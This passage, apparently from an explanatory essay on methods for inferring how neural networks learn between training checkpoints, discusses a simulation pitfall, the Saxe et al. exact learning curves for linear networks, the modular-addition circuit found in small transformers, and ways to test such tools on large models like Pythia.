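Reusing cells in a simulation can also make a method look better than it is. Nguyen and Malysheva simulated one set of particles and recorded it at all five times, which is impossible in an experiment that destroys the cells it measures. With the reused particles, their method's error was 0.40 or 0.21, depending on how it weighted the data. When they drew new particles for every snapshot, the errors rose to 1.65 and 1.01, and the method no longer appeared successful.

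The method used only averages over each snapshot, without the particles' identities, but reusing the same particles still makes changes in those averages much less noisy. Suppose every particle's value rises by 0.01 between two snapshots, and values vary among particles with a standard deviation of 1. With the same 1,500 particles in both snapshots, the average rises by exactly 0.01. With 1,500 new particles in the second snapshot, chance alone typically changes the average by about 0.037, which hides the rise.

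This mistake is easy to make because a simulator naturally produces whole paths. An AI model checking the team's code found the mistake, and the team withdrew the claims that depended on it. The comparison also shows how much can be learned by tracking individuals, which barcodes partly do for real cells.

### A network whose learning curve has a formula

For most networks, nobody can calculate how training will go without running it. An exception is a *linear network*, which only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives a formula for how such a network learns when it has two layers of weights.

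They split the training data into *modes*, each linking a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs. In data about living things, one mode might separate animals from plants and a weaker one birds from fish. If s is the strength of a mode in the data, the network has to learn two weights, a in the first layer and b in the second, whose product u = ab equals s. With time measured in units of one divided by the learning rate,

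da/dt = b(s − ab),  db/dt = a(s − ab).

Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so learning is slow while both are small. If the two start equal, then du/dt = 2u(s − u), and

u(t) = s e<sup>2st</sup> / (e<sup>2st</sup> − 1 + s/u<sub>0</sub>),

where u<sub>0</sub> is the starting value. The curve stays nearly flat, rises quickly and then levels off at s. The network has learned half the mode at t = ln(s/u<sub>0</sub> − 1)/(2s).

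Suppose the data contain two modes, with strengths 3 and 1, and both start at 0.001. The network has learned half of the strong mode at t = 1.33 and half of the weak one at t = 3.45. Here is what three checkpoints would show, with the loss calculated as half the sum of (s − u)²:

| Time | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong mode learned** | 0.03% | 99.9% | 100% |
| **Weak mode learned** | 0.1% | 13% | 96% |
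| **Loss** | 5.00 | 0.38 | 0.001 |

With checkpoints only at 0 and 5, the network seems to learn both modes together. Adding a checkpoint at 2.5 shows which mode the network learns first, but not how quickly. The strong mode goes from 10% to 90% in 0.73 time units, whereas a straight line between the checkpoints at 0 and 2.5 would suggest 2. The loss is also misleading, because it has completed 92% of its fall by 2.5, when the network has barely begun to learn the weak mode.

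A program that fitted curves of exactly this form could fill in the missing speeds. But as with simulated cells, its success would depend on sharing an assumption with the test.

The formula holds exactly only for starting weights that keep the modes from interfering with one another. Saxe and colleagues found it was still a reasonable approximation for linear networks with small random starting weights, and for a nonlinear network on the same task. They caution that the match with nonlinear networks probably depends on the task. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) explains that adding layers to a linear network changes how it learns, but that it can still represent only linear relationships.

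### Modular addition

Hu and colleagues use modular addition, the task of finding the remainder when a sum is divided by 113. No linear network can learn this task, but Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer does it.

The method resembles reading a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. If each hour is 30°, then 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°, and together they make 420°, which points in the same direction as 60°, or 2. The network similarly turns each number into angles. For inputs a and b, it gives a possible answer c a score that is roughly a sum of terms

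cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for a few whole numbers k, called frequencies. Every term equals 1 when c is correct. With k = 1 alone, the next number along would score 0.998, so the network adds several frequencies to separate the right answer from the others.

Since researchers know which frequencies the finished network uses, they can measure how far this method has formed at each earlier checkpoint. They either remove all frequencies except these from the scores and measure how well the network still performs, or remove only these and measure how much performance drops. Nanda and colleagues found that the method formed gradually while the network was still failing on new pairs of numbers, before accuracy on those pairs rose sharply.

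This provides a known answer for testing tools that detect stages in training. For example, one could check whether the states in Hu and colleagues' hidden Markov model separate the period when the method forms from the period before it. A tool that detected only the jump in accuracy would date the method's formation too late.

The known truth is limited here too. Networks with different starting weights can settle on different frequencies, so researchers must analyse each finished network before they can measure how it developed. Their measures also track only the method that the finished network uses, so they could miss one that appeared briefly during training and then disappeared.

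### From small tests to large models

Failing one of these tests is more informative than passing it. If a tool can't recover the order of two modes from suitable checkpoints, we have little reason to trust it on a model with billions of weights. But a tool that succeeds may still fail on a large model, which learns many things at once. Even in the linear network, modes with strengths of 1 and 1.1 reach the halfway point at times 3.45 and 3.18, so checkpoints 2.5 time units apart would rarely show which came first. In a large model, the modes may also interact, and nobody has a complete list of what there is to learn.

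Researchers can test some inferences directly on large models by hiding checkpoints. For example, they could use Pythia's checkpoints at steps 3,000 and 5,000 to predict what the network could do at step 4,000, then compare the prediction with the real checkpoint. This is a stronger test than hiding a sample of cells because the hidden checkpoint comes from the same run as the others, so the test can detect a wrong path as well as a wrong distribution. It can't detect brief events between the checkpoints or determine which features correspond across checkpoints.

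Another option would be to plant an event, much as Nguyen and Malysheva planted a circulation. Researchers could continue training two copies of a checkpoint and add text in an invented language to the training data of only one, starting at a known step. A tool for dating new abilities should detect no ability in that language before that step, or at any step in the other copy. The exact step at which the model learned the language would still be uncertain, but frequent tests could narrow it down. Success would be encouraging, although an invented language is probably easier to detect than an ability that depends on many gradual changes across the network.
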